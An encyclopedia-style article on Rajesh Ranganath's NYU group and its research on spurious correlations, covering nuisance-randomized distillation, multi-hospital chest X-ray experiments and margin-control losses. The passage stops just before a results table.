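# Rajesh Ranganath's research on shortcut learning and spurious correlations

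## Ranganath, his group and the problem of spurious correlations

Rajesh Ranganath is a computer scientist at New York University (NYU) who works on machine learning, especially probabilistic models and their use in medicine. Since 2021, part of his group's research has dealt with spurious correlations, a common problem in predictive models. A model can score well in training by relying on a feature that merely tends to accompany the right answer, but it then fails on data where the two no longer occur together. The usual example is a classifier that tells cows from penguins by checking for grass or snow. The group began with a correction for cases where the misleading feature is known (nuisance-randomized distillation, 2021) and in 2023 traced part of the problem to the training loss. Since 2024, it has also studied how developers train language models on human preferences.

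### Career and collaborators

Ranganath is an associate professor of computer science and data science, according to the NYU Center for Data Science's page *Rajesh Ranganath*. NYU's medical school also lists him in its Department of Population Health on its page *Rajesh Ranganath, PhD*. On his own site, he reports an undergraduate degree from Stanford, a doctorate from Princeton under David Blei, a prominent researcher in Bayesian machine learning, and a stint as a research affiliate at MIT's Institute for Medical Engineering and Science.

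His best-known early paper, written with Sean Gerrish and Blei in 2014, is *Black box variational inference*. A Bayesian model explains data through hidden variables, but computing the distribution of those variables given the data is usually intractable. Variational inference takes a simpler distribution and adjusts it until it is close to the true one, but each new model used to need its own derivation by hand. The 2014 algorithm estimates the direction of adjustment from random samples, so the same code works for many models. The paper later won a test-of-time award from the statistics and machine learning conference AISTATS, according to his group's page. His medical research from the same period includes *Deep survival analysis* (2016), which used the records of 313,000 patients to rank people by their risk of coronary heart disease, and ranked them better than the Framingham score that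 doctors use.

A brief web and news search under Ranganath's name found no public statement on AI risk or governance, so his views have to be inferred from his papers, some of which address how medicine should check its prediction models. *From algorithms to action* (2024), by Wouter van Amsterdam, Ranganath and three co-authors, argues that current guidelines for validating such models, including the American Joint Committee on Cancer's checklist, do not protect against a model that predicts accurately but does harm when doctors act on it. An earlier paper by van Amsterdam, Ranganath and others describes how this can happen. If a model predicts that certain patients will do badly, and doctors therefore treat them less, those patients do badly and the model appears accurate.

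Aahlad Puli is the first author of the group's three main papers on spurious correlations. Puli completed a doctorate under Ranganath in September 2024 and stayed at NYU as a faculty fellow, and the computer science department awarded Puli its 2025 prize for the most outstanding dissertation. Lily Zhang co-wrote two of those papers and later worked on preference training. Her doctoral advisers were Ranganath and Kyle Cranmer, according to the NYU Center for Data Science's *Lily Zhang* page. Yoav Wald came to NYU as a faculty fellow in 2023 and left in 2026 for an assistant professorship in Haifa, according to Technion's *Wald, Yoav* page. Wald led a tutorial on spurious correlations at NeurIPS 2024, and Puli's CV also lists the tutorial.

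Mark Goldstein, another of Ranganath's doctoral students, was first author of a 2022 paper on what to do when some records lack the misleading variable. Goldstein has been a research fellow at the Flatiron Institute in New York since September 2025, according to the Simons Foundation's *Mark Goldstein* page. Eric Oermann, a co-author of the 2021 paper, is a neurosurgeon at NYU's medical school. He also builds clinical language models, according to Fordham's *Eric Oermann* profile.

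### Cows, penguins and the vocabulary

In their survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) complained that the field's research is scattered across terms such as "Clever Hans behaviour", "confounders" and "shortcuts". The examples of cows and penguins, which Puli (2024) also uses in *Unlocking AI outside the training distribution*, are enough to define the terms needed here.

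Suppose a model must predict a photograph's *label*, cow or penguin. The background is a *nuisance* because it affects the photograph's appearance, but its relation to the label can change from one setting to another. Cows mostly stand on grass and penguins on snow, but a cow can stand on snow in winter and a penguin on grass in a zoo. The animal's shape is a *stable feature* (called a "semantic feature" in some of the group's papers) because its relation to the label is the same everywhere. The link between grass and cows in the training photographs is a *spurious correlation*, and if the trained model relies on the background, the background is a *shortcut*. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later used on. The shift that matters most here is a change in which backgrounds go with which animals.

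*Standard training* means minimising the average cross-entropy loss on the training data by gradient descent. For n photographs x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, and a model with adjustable weights θ that assigns a probability to each label, the quantity to minimise is

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ).

Each photograph contributes minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. This value is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that lower the total. The papers call this procedure empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or "default-ERM". The formula has no term for backgrounds or shapes, so any two ways of lowering L by the same amount count equally.

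Average accuracy can hide the result. Take an invented training set of 1,000 photographs in which nine animals out of ten stand on their usual ground, and a model that looks only at the ground:

| Group | Photographs | Accuracy of the background-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 450 | 100% |
| Penguin on snow | 450 | 100% |
| Cow on snow | 50 | 0% |
| Penguin on grass | 50 | 0% |

The model's average accuracy is 90%. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of label and nuisance where it does worst, is zero. If the proportions reverse when the model is used, so that nine in ten animals stand on the wrong ground, its average accuracy drops to 10%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

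Puli's dissertation mentions less artificial cases, such as celebrity photographs in which gender correlates with hair colour, and film reviews in which a director's name correlates with praise while the director is making popular films. It also argues that it is impossible to tell from a single dataset which correlations are spurious, a point that shapes all the group's subsequent work. Within one dataset, grass and cow-shape are both predictors of "cow". Telling them apart takes further knowledge, such as a second dataset where the relation between grass and cows differs, or a person who knows what a cow is.

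### The usual account around 2020

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the problem its common name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They defined a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder test conditions, and proposed that many seemingly separate problems with deep learning are symptoms of shortcut learning.

Most researchers at the time attributed shortcuts to a difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on. If an animal is blurred or half hidden in some training photographs, its shape can be ambiguous. The background then adds real information, since a brown smudge on grass is more likely to be a cow than a brown smudge on snow. A model that uses both shape and background reaches a lower training loss than one that uses shape alone, and standard training will tend to find it. On this account,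 the training procedure works as intended, and the model fails later because the data shifted.

Researchers then proposed remedies that use information missing from a single set of labelled examples. Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment, so it needs data from several environments. Group-robust training, in the version that Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published around the same time, minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss instead of the average loss, which requires group labels (such as cow on snow or penguin on grass) for the training examples.

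This explanation does not cover why models also take shortcuts when the stable feature alone is enough to classify every training example and the background adds no information. The group's 2023 work on the training loss addressed that gap. But the older explanation remains plausible for noisy problems such as reading X-rays, where the disease is often hard to see.

### When a second hospital makes a model worse

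When a model works at one hospital but fails at another, the standard advice is to collect data from both. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested that advice in *When More is Less* on four public collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR-JPG, CheXpert, the NIH's Chest X-ray8 and PadChest, each with 100,000 to 243,000 usable images. They treated each collection as one hospital and used nine yes-or-no labels. Seven were specific findings, such as pneumonia or edema (fluid in the lungs), and the other two were "any disease" and "no finding".

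For each label and ordered pair of hospitals, they trained a standard image network twice, once on the first hospital's images and once on both hospitals' images. They tested both versions on held-out images from the two hospitals, divided into four groups by hospital and whether the patient had the disease. Twelve ordered pairs and nine labels gave 108 comparisons. The test included the hospital that supplied the added data, which strongly favours adding data, yet worst-group accuracy still fell in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%).

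The cause that Compton and colleagues propose starts with differences in how common each disease is at each hospital. Edema appears in 26% of the CheXpert images and 1.2% of the PadChest images. Merging the two datasets creates a spurious correlation between hospital and disease: about 98% of the images with edema come from CheXpert, so knowing an image's hospital helps predict whether the patient has edema. This correlation is absent within either dataset alone, because all its images come from the same hospital.

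A model can exploit this only if it can tell the hospitals apart, and X-rays contain many traces of the scanner and the hospital's routine. The researchers cut a patch of 8 by 8 pixels from the centre of each image, enlarged it, and trained a network to identify its source. The network separated MIMIC and CheXpert from NIH and PadChest with 99.6% accuracy, and picked the right one of the four 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A simple linear classifier could also identify the hospital almost perfectly from the internal representations of networks trained only to predict disease, even for hospitals those networks had never seen. The same representations predicted disease with 70 to 80% accuracy.

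That shows the shortcut was available. To check whether models used it, the researchers split the test images by whether a rule based only on the hospital would classify them correctly. If hospital A has more disease than hospital B, the rule "A means sick, B means healthy" is correct for A's sick patients and B's healthy ones (the *shortcut group*) and wrong for everyone else (the *leftover group*). A model that starts to use this rule should improve on the shortcut group and get worse on the leftover group, while better use of anatomy should not reduce accuracy on either group. In 37 of the 47 cases where worst-group accuracy fell, accuracy rose on the shortcut group and fell on the leftover group.

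The shortcut explains most of the 47 cases better than simple under-diagnosis does, though the experiment does not fully separate the two. Most of these diseases are rare, and a model that sees a smaller share of sick patients in training will tend to diagnose disease less often at every hospital, which lowers accuracy on the sick even if the model ignores scanner traces. The data partly fit this explanation, since for most diseases, the rarer the disease was in the added hospital compared with the original one, the worse the effect of adding that hospital's data. But under-diagnosis alone should raise accuracy on healthy patients everywhere, and accuracy fell in the leftover group, which includes the healthy patients of the high-disease hospital. Different labelling habits at the hospitals may also play a part.

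The extra data also helped. When the researchers shrank the merged training set to the size of the single-hospital one, the share of cases that got worse rose from 43% to 51%, so the larger quantity of data had been offsetting some of the damage. The net effect varied by disease. Detection of cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, improved almost every time, while detection of pneumonia, which was much harder for the models, rarely improved and often got much worse. Compton and colleagues guess that a model relies more on the hospital when the disease is hard to see, which would fit the usual account. The choice of measure also matters. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that training on two hospitals improved average accuracy. Both findings can be true, because the average can rise while one of the four groups gets worse.

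### Why balancing is not enough

To try to remove the correlation that unequal disease rates can create, Compton and colleagues discarded images, mostly of healthy patients, from the hospital with less disease until the rates matched. In the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had hurt performance, the model trained on balanced data beat the one trained on unbalanced data 45 times. But it beat the model trained on a single hospital in only 33 of those 45, so in the other 12 it would still have been better to leave the second hospital out. Balancing made performance worse in 26 of the 61 cases where adding the second hospital had helped.

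Balancing sometimes lowers worst-group accuracy, partly because it discards data. Worst-group accuracy fell in 27% of tasks after balancing, but in 16% when the size of the training set was held fixed. Discarding healthy patients also raises the overall share of sick ones, which may explain some of the improvement seen in other tasks. The team did not try reweighting, which balances the data without discarding any.

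The deeper reason comes from the group's 2021 theory. Balancing makes the label and nuisance independent across the whole dataset, but they can still depend on each other once the input is known. Suppose photographs are so poor that only their overall brightness survives, and that brightness reflects both the animal and the ground. In a balanced collection, the animal tells you nothing about the ground. Yet given a photograph of middling brightness, a dark animal implies bright ground and a bright animal implies dark ground. A model that predicts the animal from brightness therefore depends on how common each background was, and its predictions can go wrong when that changes. The problem disappears if the input reveals the nuisance with certainty. The X-ray results offer weak support, from one label out of nine. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), and the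 hospital was also hardest to predict from the atelectasis models' representations, at 93% accuracy against 99%. The theoretical problem is real, though, and is why nuisance-randomized distillation adds a second step after balancing.

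## 2021 to 2024: correcting for a known nuisance

Nuisance-randomized distillation (NuRD) is a way to train a model when the nuisance is known for every training example. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. Unlike invariant risk minimisation, it is designed for data from a single source. NuRD first reweights the training data so that the label and the nuisance are independent, then trains a model on the reweighted data with a penalty for keeping information about the nuisance.

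### What may change between training and use

No method can prepare a model for every distribution shift, so NuRD assumes that only the relation between nuisance and label changes. Let y be the label, z the nuisance and x the image. In every setting D, the data follow

p_D(y, z, x) = p(y) p_D(z | y) p(x | z, y).

Only the middle factor depends on D. Cows may stand on grass 90% of the time in one country and 10% in another, but a cow on grass looks the same in both. In causal terms, the animal and the ground together cause the photograph, and the process that turns them into pixels stays fixed. This assumption can fail in medicine. If patients at one hospital have later-stage pneumonia than patients at another, their lungs look different, and the last factor changes too. The formula also holds the share of each label constant, although a model builder who knows the new shares can correct for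 them with weights.

### Balancing with weights

The *nuisance-randomized distribution* keeps the same image process but makes label and nuisance independent:

p⊥(x, y, z) = p(x | y, z) p_tr(z) p(y),

where "tr" marks the training data. Getting there takes no new photographs. It is enough to multiply each training example's loss by p(y) / p_tr(y | z), which is the overall frequency of its label divided by the frequency of that label among examples with the same nuisance.

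In the invented set of 1,000 photographs, 450 cows stand on grass and 50 on snow, while 50 penguins stand on grass and 450 on snow. Cows are half of all the animals but 90% of those on grass, so each cow on grass gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Cows are only 10% of the animals on snow, so each cow there gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The 450 cows on grass now count as 250, and so do the 50 on snow. The same happens to the penguins, so the ground no longer predicts the animal. The drawback is that just 50 photographs now make up half of the cows' total weight.

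Counting is enough to estimate p_tr(y | z) when the nuisance z has a few values. When the nuisance is a set of pixels, such as the border of an image, a network has to estimate this probability. If the network memorised its training labels, it would give each of them a probability of 1, and the weights would reduce to p(y), which leaves the spurious correlation in place. Puli and colleagues therefore split the data into parts and compute the weights for each part with a network trained on the others.

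### Features that mix label and nuisance

Balancing alone is not enough for features that reflect both the nuisance and the label, such as a photograph's overall brightness. Puli and colleagues illustrate this with two measurements:

x₁ = y − z + noise
x₂ = y + z + noise

In their experiment, y is 0 or 1, x₁ is very noisy (variance 9) and x₂ has little noise (variance 0.01). On balanced data, a good predictor relies mainly on x₂, which averages 1 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 0. In the test setting, z averages −0.9 when y = 1 and +0.9 when y = 0, so x₂ averages 0.1 when y = 1 and 0.9 when y = 0. A predictor that relies on x₂ therefore tends to choose the wrong label. The sum x₁ + x₂ avoids this problem because z cancels, leaving 2y plus noise.

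A representation r(x), which is what the model extracts from the input, is *uncorrelating* if the label y and the nuisance z remain independent under p⊥ given r(x). The sum is uncorrelating, but x₂ alone is not, because when x₂ is about 1, z near 0 implies y = 1 and z near 1 implies y = 0.

Using the sum is safe but reduces accuracy, because the sum includes the noise in x₁. The best linear predictor of this kind is right 62% of the time in the test setting, and NuRD reached 58%. Standard training scored 84% on data like its training set but 39% in the test setting, which is worse than guessing.

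### What the theorem guarantees

Puli and colleagues measure performance by the average log-probability that a model gives to the true label. They prove that, for any uncorrelating representation r, the predictor p⊥(y | r(x)) does at least as well in every setting of the family as predicting from the overall label frequencies alone, which standard training does not guarantee.

Their main theorem helps choose between uncorrelating representations. Suppose that for one of them, r*, no other uncorrelating representation adds information about the label y once r*(x) and z are known. Then r* performs at least as well as the others in every setting. It also carries the most information about y on balanced data, and any uncorrelating representation that carries as much performs equally well everywhere. This last result is useful because it lets a programmer pursue the best performance on unseen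 test sets by maximising that information on reweighted training data. For cows and penguins, r* could be the animal cut out from its background.

The comparison covers only uncorrelating representations. A model that uses the background can still beat r* wherever the old correlation holds, so NuRD makes sense only for someone who expects the correlation to change.

The second step, distillation, maximises

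E_p⊥[log p_θ(y | r(x))] − λ I([y, r(x)]; z).

The first term rewards accurate prediction on balanced data. In the second, I is mutual information, which is zero exactly when the label and representation together are independent of the nuisance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A second network, the critic, estimates I. It is trained to distinguish genuine combinations of y, r(x) and z from combinations in which z comes from another example, and if it can, some dependence remains. This penalty is stricter than the theorem requires, in order to rule out useless representations such as "there is snow". That representation counts as uncorrelating because snow predicts nothing once the data are balanced, and training could otherwise get stuck on it.

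### Results on images

Puli and colleagues tested NuRD on three image tasks where random guessing would be 50% accurate. In each task, 90% of the training examples followed the spurious correlation and 90% of the test examples went against it.

| Task | Nuisance supplied | Standard training | NuRD with reweighting | Best to hope for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | Most intense pixel | 10% | 75% | 75% |
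| Waterbirds | Border of the image | 66% | 83% | 90% |
| Pneumonia X-rays | Border of the image | 37% | 61% | Unknown |

Colored-MNIST consists of handwritten zeros and ones in red or green. The digit matches the label only 75% of the time, so a model that ignores colour can be at most 75% accurate. Waterbirds shows water and land birds on water or land backgrounds. The 90% figure comes from a model trained on data without the correlation. Most of the pneumonia X-rays came from the MIMIC collection, and most of the healthy ones came from CheXpert.

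The X-ray result is the least convincing of the three. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, the test set had only 400, and the researchers call the accuracy too low for clinical use. NuRD also scored 75% on held-out X-rays that followed the training correlation, 14 points above its test score. On Waterbirds the gap was two points. A representation free of all traces of the hospital would do equally well on both sets of X-rays, so some traces probably remained. This is unsurprising because a scanner affects the whole image, and the researchers gave NuRD only the border as the nuisance.

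Puli and colleagues compared their method only with standard training in these experiments. They argue that other methods need several environments or a nuisance with few values. That objection holds when the nuisance is a border of pixels, but the X-rays also had a simple hospital label that group-robust training could have used.

A second version of NuRD replaces the weights with an image generator that produces every combination of label and nuisance. It scored 68% on Colored-MNIST and 41% on the X-rays. On Waterbirds, classifiers trained on the generated images did no better than chance on real ones, perhaps because the generator was trained on only about 3,500 images.

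### Two causal proposals from the same year

In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) start from a check that practitioners already use, which is to change something irrelevant in the input and see whether the prediction changes. They call a predictor f *counterfactually invariant* if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, where X(z) is the input as it would have been if the nuisance had been z. Nobody observes the same review under both z and z′, so the researchers derive weaker conditions that can be tested with ordinary data.

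The right condition depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. When a reviewer writes a text to explain a star rating, the label causes the text, and predictions must be independent of the nuisance among examples with the same label. When readers vote on whether a review is helpful, the text causes the label. If a hidden common cause links the label and the nuisance in this second case, predictions must be independent of the nuisance overall. Choosing the wrong condition can backfire. On Amazon reviews where the label caused the text, penalising overall dependence made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

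NuRD's family describes data in which the label causes the input, and for such data the two methods are nearly the same. On balanced data, NuRD's penalty amounts to the same requirement of independence among examples with the same label. In theory, though, NuRD's uncorrelating condition lets predictions vary with the nuisance in ways that counterfactual invariance forbids. For example, an animal's shape is less reliable in a dark photograph, so a model can reasonably be less confident when the lighting is poor. NuRD's algorithm loses this advantage because it uses a stricter penalty than the theory requires.

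Maggie Makar and colleagues also proposed reweighting in 2021, combined with a penalty for overall dependence between the representation and the nuisance. They showed that the balanced predictor has the lowest error among models whose error is the same in every setting, provided that the input reveals the stable features. Both rival algorithms need a nuisance with a few discrete values. NuRD can use one as complicated as a border of pixels, which is its clearest practical advantage.

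### When the nuisance is partly missing

The main objection to all three methods is that someone must know the nuisance and record it. Hospitals rarely record which scanner or department produced an image, and patients often leave demographic questions blank.

In *Learning Invariant Representations with Missing Data*, Goldstein, Puli and colleagues (2021) address the case where the nuisance is missing from some records. They prove that the obvious solution, applying the independence penalty only to the complete records, can fail in two ways. A model can look independent of the nuisance on those records but depend on it in the population, and the penalty can reject a model that is truly independent.

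Their solution borrows from causal inference. Let Δ be 1 if a record includes z and 0 otherwise, let G be the probability that it does, and let m be the value of z predicted from the image and label. Then

E[z] = E[Δz/G − ((Δ − G)/G) m],

and the right-hand side uses z only where someone recorded it. The equation holds if either G or m is correct, so the estimate is "doubly robust". Goldstein and colleagues extend it from the average of z to the penalty, which compares the model's outputs across values of the nuisance. They also test simpler versions that use only G or only m.

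They tried these on handwritten digits with textured backgrounds, where the texture was often missing. Test accuracy was 13% with no penalty, 63% with a penalty on complete records only, 72% with the doubly robust estimate and 73% with m alone. Using G alone gave 64%, barely better than using only complete records. With no data missing, accuracy was 74%.

The gains nearly vanished on real hospital data, where the task was to predict whether a patient would stay in intensive care for more than two and a half days. Recorded race was the nuisance. Accuracy was 64% with no penalty, 66% with m alone and 62% with the doubly robust estimate. The method also assumes that whether a value is missing depends only on the image and label. That assumption can fail if patients withhold an answer because of what the answer is.

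### Finding the nuisance by destroying the meaning

When nobody recorded the nuisance, a method needs other knowledge in its place. In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) prove that for any learning algorithm, there is a family of settings where the balanced predictor is 90% accurate in every setting, but the algorithm, trained on inputs and labels from one setting, does no better than chance in another. They prove this by constructing two families that share the same training data but require opposite predictions elsewhere.

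They propose using knowledge of the stable features instead, because people often know roughly what makes a bird a waterbird even if they cannot list everything that might mislead a model. The researchers destroy the meaningful content and train a model on what remains. If this model still predicts the label better than chance, it must be using nuisances, and its predictions can replace p_tr(y | z) in NuRD's weights.

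They call these transformations *semantic corruptions*. Cutting an image into patches and shuffling them destroys a bird's shape but leaves the texture of water. Masking the centre hides the bird or the heart. For X-rays, where the heart is a large, bright and even area, they also removed low frequencies or bright pixels. They compared these corruptions with two ordinary distortions, noise and random cropping, on Waterbirds and on detecting cardiomegaly, which they chose because pneumonia detection was poor even when the nuisance was known.

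| Source of NuRD's weights | Waterbirds | Cardiomegaly |
|---|---|---|
| Known nuisance | 87.2% | 81.7% |
| Shuffled patches | 86.9% | 77.0% |
| Masked centre | 86.9% | 78.7% |
| Low frequencies removed | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Bright pixels removed | 86.9% | 71.0% |
| Added noise | 82.0% | 69.0% |
| Random cropping | 73.7% | 59.9% |
| None (standard training) | 68.0% | 65.3% |

On Waterbirds, three corruptions work almost as well as using the known nuisance. Plain noise also achieves most of the same gain, so careful design matters less there than the table first suggests. Masking the centre is also close to the 2021 method of supplying the border. On the X-rays, the harder test, shuffled patches still recover about 70% of the possible gain.

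The idea also works with other correction methods and with text. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and it often relies on shared words or on negations such as "not". Shuffling the word order destroys much of the meaning but keeps those cues. The correction method Just Train Twice gives extra weight to examples that a first model gets wrong. Shuffling raised its worst-group accuracy from 71.3% to 74.3%, compared with 67.9% for standard training. Its average accuracy with shuffling was 79.7%, below the 82.4% of standard training.

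The remaining assumption is that the corruption destroys the stable features and leaves the nuisance intact. If small beaks survive the shuffling, the correction makes the final model ignore beaks. If dogs often appear alongside cows, shuffling destroys the dogs as well, and the final model can still use them as a shortcut. Puli, Joshi and colleagues bound the resulting error by the distance between the corrupted model's predictions and p_tr(y | z), but nobody can measure that distance without knowing the nuisance. They suggest choosing the patch size or other settings on validation data. But in several of their experiments, the validation data included group labels or examples designed to expose the shortcut, so those experiments still used some knowledge of the nuisance.

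### Unfamiliar objects on familiar backgrounds

A model that relies on the background can also fail to detect that an object belongs to none of its classes. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) give the example of a bird classifier, which may confidently label a boat on water as a waterbird. They found that detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the correlation between background and label in the training data grew.

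In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhang and Ranganath (2023) explain the failure and adapt NuRD to fix it. Some detectors flag an input when the classifier's output is unconfident. If that output depends mostly on the background, a boat on water produces the same confidence as a waterbird. Reweighting should help these detectors. Other detectors flag an input when its internal representation is far from those of the training data. The representation of a boat on water matches those of the training data in its water features, which hides the difference in the object. Zhang and Ranganath add NuRD's independence penalty for these detectors.

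Zhang and Ranganath measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a random familiar one. Random guessing scores 50. On a version of Waterbirds with a 70% correlation, reweighting raised a confidence-based detector's score from 82.1 to 86.9. Ming, Yin and Li had tried five existing methods for handling distribution shift, including invariant risk minimisation and group-robust training, and got scores between 81.1 and 82.9. Zhang and Ranganath attribute these results to how the data were grouped. If one group contains only water backgrounds and another only land, a model's good performance on one does not constrain its performance on the other.

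The independence penalty was less reliable. It usually helped detectors based on representations, but it failed on Colored-MNIST and gave erratic results on celebrity photographs with a strong correlation. It also left much of the background information in place. On Waterbirds, a separate classifier could still identify the background from the representation with an AUROC of about 74, down from 92. Regenerating the Waterbirds images with a different random seed changed the scores a lot, though reweighting helped with all four seeds. Someone still has to specify the nuisance, although using the image border worked about as well as using exact background labels.

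A later paper, *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tries to drop that requirement by adjusting the typical representation of each class after training, without extra data or knowledge of the spurious correlation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a more basic criticism. It argues that an input can produce low confidence or an unusual representation without being unfamiliar, and vice versa, so detectors based on these signals make errors that cannot be eliminated. Zhang and Ranganath's correction improves the classifier but keeps those detectors, so the criticism applies to it as well.

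## 2023: why models take shortcuts they do not need

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines why models rely on shortcuts that add nothing to their predictions. The usual explanation is that a shortcut improves predictions on the training data. One task uses CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, and requires a model to tell blond hair from other hair. The person's gender adds no information about the label once the hair is visible. A model that used only hair colour could bring the training loss to zero, and it would keep working if the share of blond men changed, but standard training still produces models that rely on gender.

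### A task with a perfect feature

Puli and colleagues reproduced the problem in a task simple enough to analyse. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The shortcut z equals y in 90% of the training examples and −y in the rest. The input is

x = [Bz, y, δ],

where B = 10 and δ consists of 298 random numbers from a standard normal distribution, which makes 300 dimensions in all. The second entry is the label itself, so a linear model could ignore everything else and never make a mistake. The factor B lets a small weight on the shortcut move the model's score a long way. It mimics the common finding that networks learn shortcuts first.

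A linear model trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% accuracy on them. On test data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time, its accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the training set. The training loss had fallen to about 10⁻⁹, so the optimisation was not stuck. Accuracy on new examples was about 90% in the shortcut group, where the shortcut gives the right answer, and about 30% in the leftover group, where it gives the wrong one. The training loss went to zero in both groups. The model had in effect memorised the leftover training examples by fitting their random noise.

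### The cheapest way to fit every example

The *margin* of an example is the model's score multiplied by the true label, and the cross-entropy loss on it is log(1 + e^(−margin)). This loss falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent can keep lowering the loss by enlarging the weights, but the predictions depend only on the weights' direction. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that this direction converges to that of the *max-margin solution*, which is the set of weights with the smallest squared norm (the sum of the squared weights) that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

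Whether the model uses the shortcut then depends on which weights have the smallest norm. For example, a training set might have 2,000 examples, 10 of which the shortcut gets wrong, with 1,000 noise dimensions and B = 100. A weight of 1 on the stable feature gives every example a margin of exactly 1, with a squared norm of 1.

Now put a weight of 3/B, or 0.03, on the shortcut instead. This adds 3 to the margins of the 1,990 examples in the shortcut group and subtracts 3 from those of the other 10, and it costs only 0.0009. To repair the 10, give the noise dimensions the weights

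(5/1000) Σ yᵢδᵢ,

summed over those 10 examples. The product of an example's noise vector with itself is about 1,000, because it adds up 1,000 squares that average 1. Its product with another example's noise is close to zero by comparison, typically about 32 in either direction. The noise weights therefore add about 5 to the margin of each leftover example, which brings it to about 2. They shift the other 1,990 margins by only about 0.5, so those stay near 3. Scaling all the weights up slightly would rescue any straggler.

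The noise weights have a squared norm of about (5/1000)² × 10 × 1,000 = 0.25. The whole solution has a quarter of the squared norm needed to use the stable feature alone, so gradient descent will not settle on the stable feature. On a new leftover example, whose noise is unrelated to that of the ten memorised examples, the margin is about −3, so the prediction is wrong.

### What the theorems cover

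This example only rules out a model that uses nothing but the stable feature. Theorem 1 rules out any mixture in which the stable feature counts for at least as much as the shortcut. Let n be the number of training examples, k the number in the leftover group and d the number of input dimensions, and let w_z and w_y be the weights on the shortcut and the stable feature. There are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that if

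n > N₀, 0 < k < n/10, d ≥ C₁ k log(3n) and B > C₂ √(d/k),

then with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) the max-margin solution has B w_z > w_y. In other words, the shortcut wins if it has few exceptions, if there is enough noise to memorise them, and if its scale is large enough. Accuracy on new leftover examples is then at most 50%, because their average margin, w_y − B w_z, is negative.

A corollary extends the result to models with fewer weights than training examples, whereas earlier theories had attributed the problem to overparameterization, meaning more weights than examples. But the guarantee is extremely loose. The constants in the proof put C₁ above five million, so the corollary needs more than 100 million training examples before it covers a single exception, while the model in the experiment fails with only 1,000. The theorem therefore establishes the direction of the effect but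 gives little information about when it sets in. In another of the paper's runs, with 200 dimensions and 1,000 examples, the model kept some weight on the shortcut and still classified every test example correctly.

Training also approaches the max-margin direction very slowly. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), which uses the same result by Soudry and colleagues in a proof about shortcuts, notes that the distance shrinks only as 1/log t after t steps. Halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, so a real training run may stop far from the max-margin solution.

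Penalising large weights is the standard way to stop a model from memorising noise, but it did not work here. In a version with 800 dimensions, the best penalty raised test accuracy only to about 50%, and larger penalties made it worse than no penalty. Puli and colleagues suggest that tightly limiting the size of the weights favours the shortcut because it changes the score most for a given weight size.

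They propose aiming for equal margins instead. In the worked case, margins were about 3 in one group and 2 in the other, while the stable feature alone gives every example the same margin. By Theorem 2, if d < n and a linear model gives every training example the same positive margin b, then with probability 1 it has weight b on the stable feature and zero on everything else. Any weight on the shortcut makes the two groups' margins differ, and the noise weights would have to cancel that difference exactly on every example, which random noise cannot do when examples outnumber dimensions. This argument fails when a model has more weights than examples, as large neural networks usually do, because many solutions then have uniform margins and some of them use the shortcut.

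### Losses that stop rewarding confidence

*Margin control* is the paper's name for losses that fall until the margin reaches some target and rise beyond it. Write m for the margin, f for the model's score, ℓ(m) for the ordinary loss log(1 + e^(−m)) and σ for the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The four versions are:

- damped loss: ℓ(m(1 − σ(m/T)))
- stitched loss: ℓ(m) up to m = u, then ℓ(2u − m)
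- log penalty: ℓ(m) + λ log(1 + f²)
- spectral decoupling: ℓ(m) + λf²

In the damped loss, T sets the target margin. The damped input m(1 − σ(m/T)) rises to a maximum of 0.278T and then falls. Setting its derivative to zero gives m/T = 1 + e^(−m/T), so the maximum occurs at a margin of about 1.278T. The paper's main text mistakenly gives the maximum value, 0.278T, as the margin, but its appendix uses the correct factor.

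On the linear task, margin control raised test accuracy to 100% or close to it within 5,000 passes. A network with one hidden layer of 200 units, trained on 3,000 examples of the same kind with 100 dimensions, also reached 100% with margin control. With standard training, its accuracy was still below 50% after 40,000 passes.

### Results on photographs and comments

Puli and colleagues then tested the losses on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments. In CivilComments, a model must recognise toxic online comments, and mentions of demographic groups act as the shortcut. The researchers compared the losses with standard training and with the two-stage methods Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast. Correct-n-Contrast uses a first model to guess the groups, then trains a second to give examples with the same label similar representations across groups.

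None of these methods needs group labels for the training examples, but researchers often use group labels on validation data to choose settings and decide when to stop training. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, first with validation group labels and then without them.

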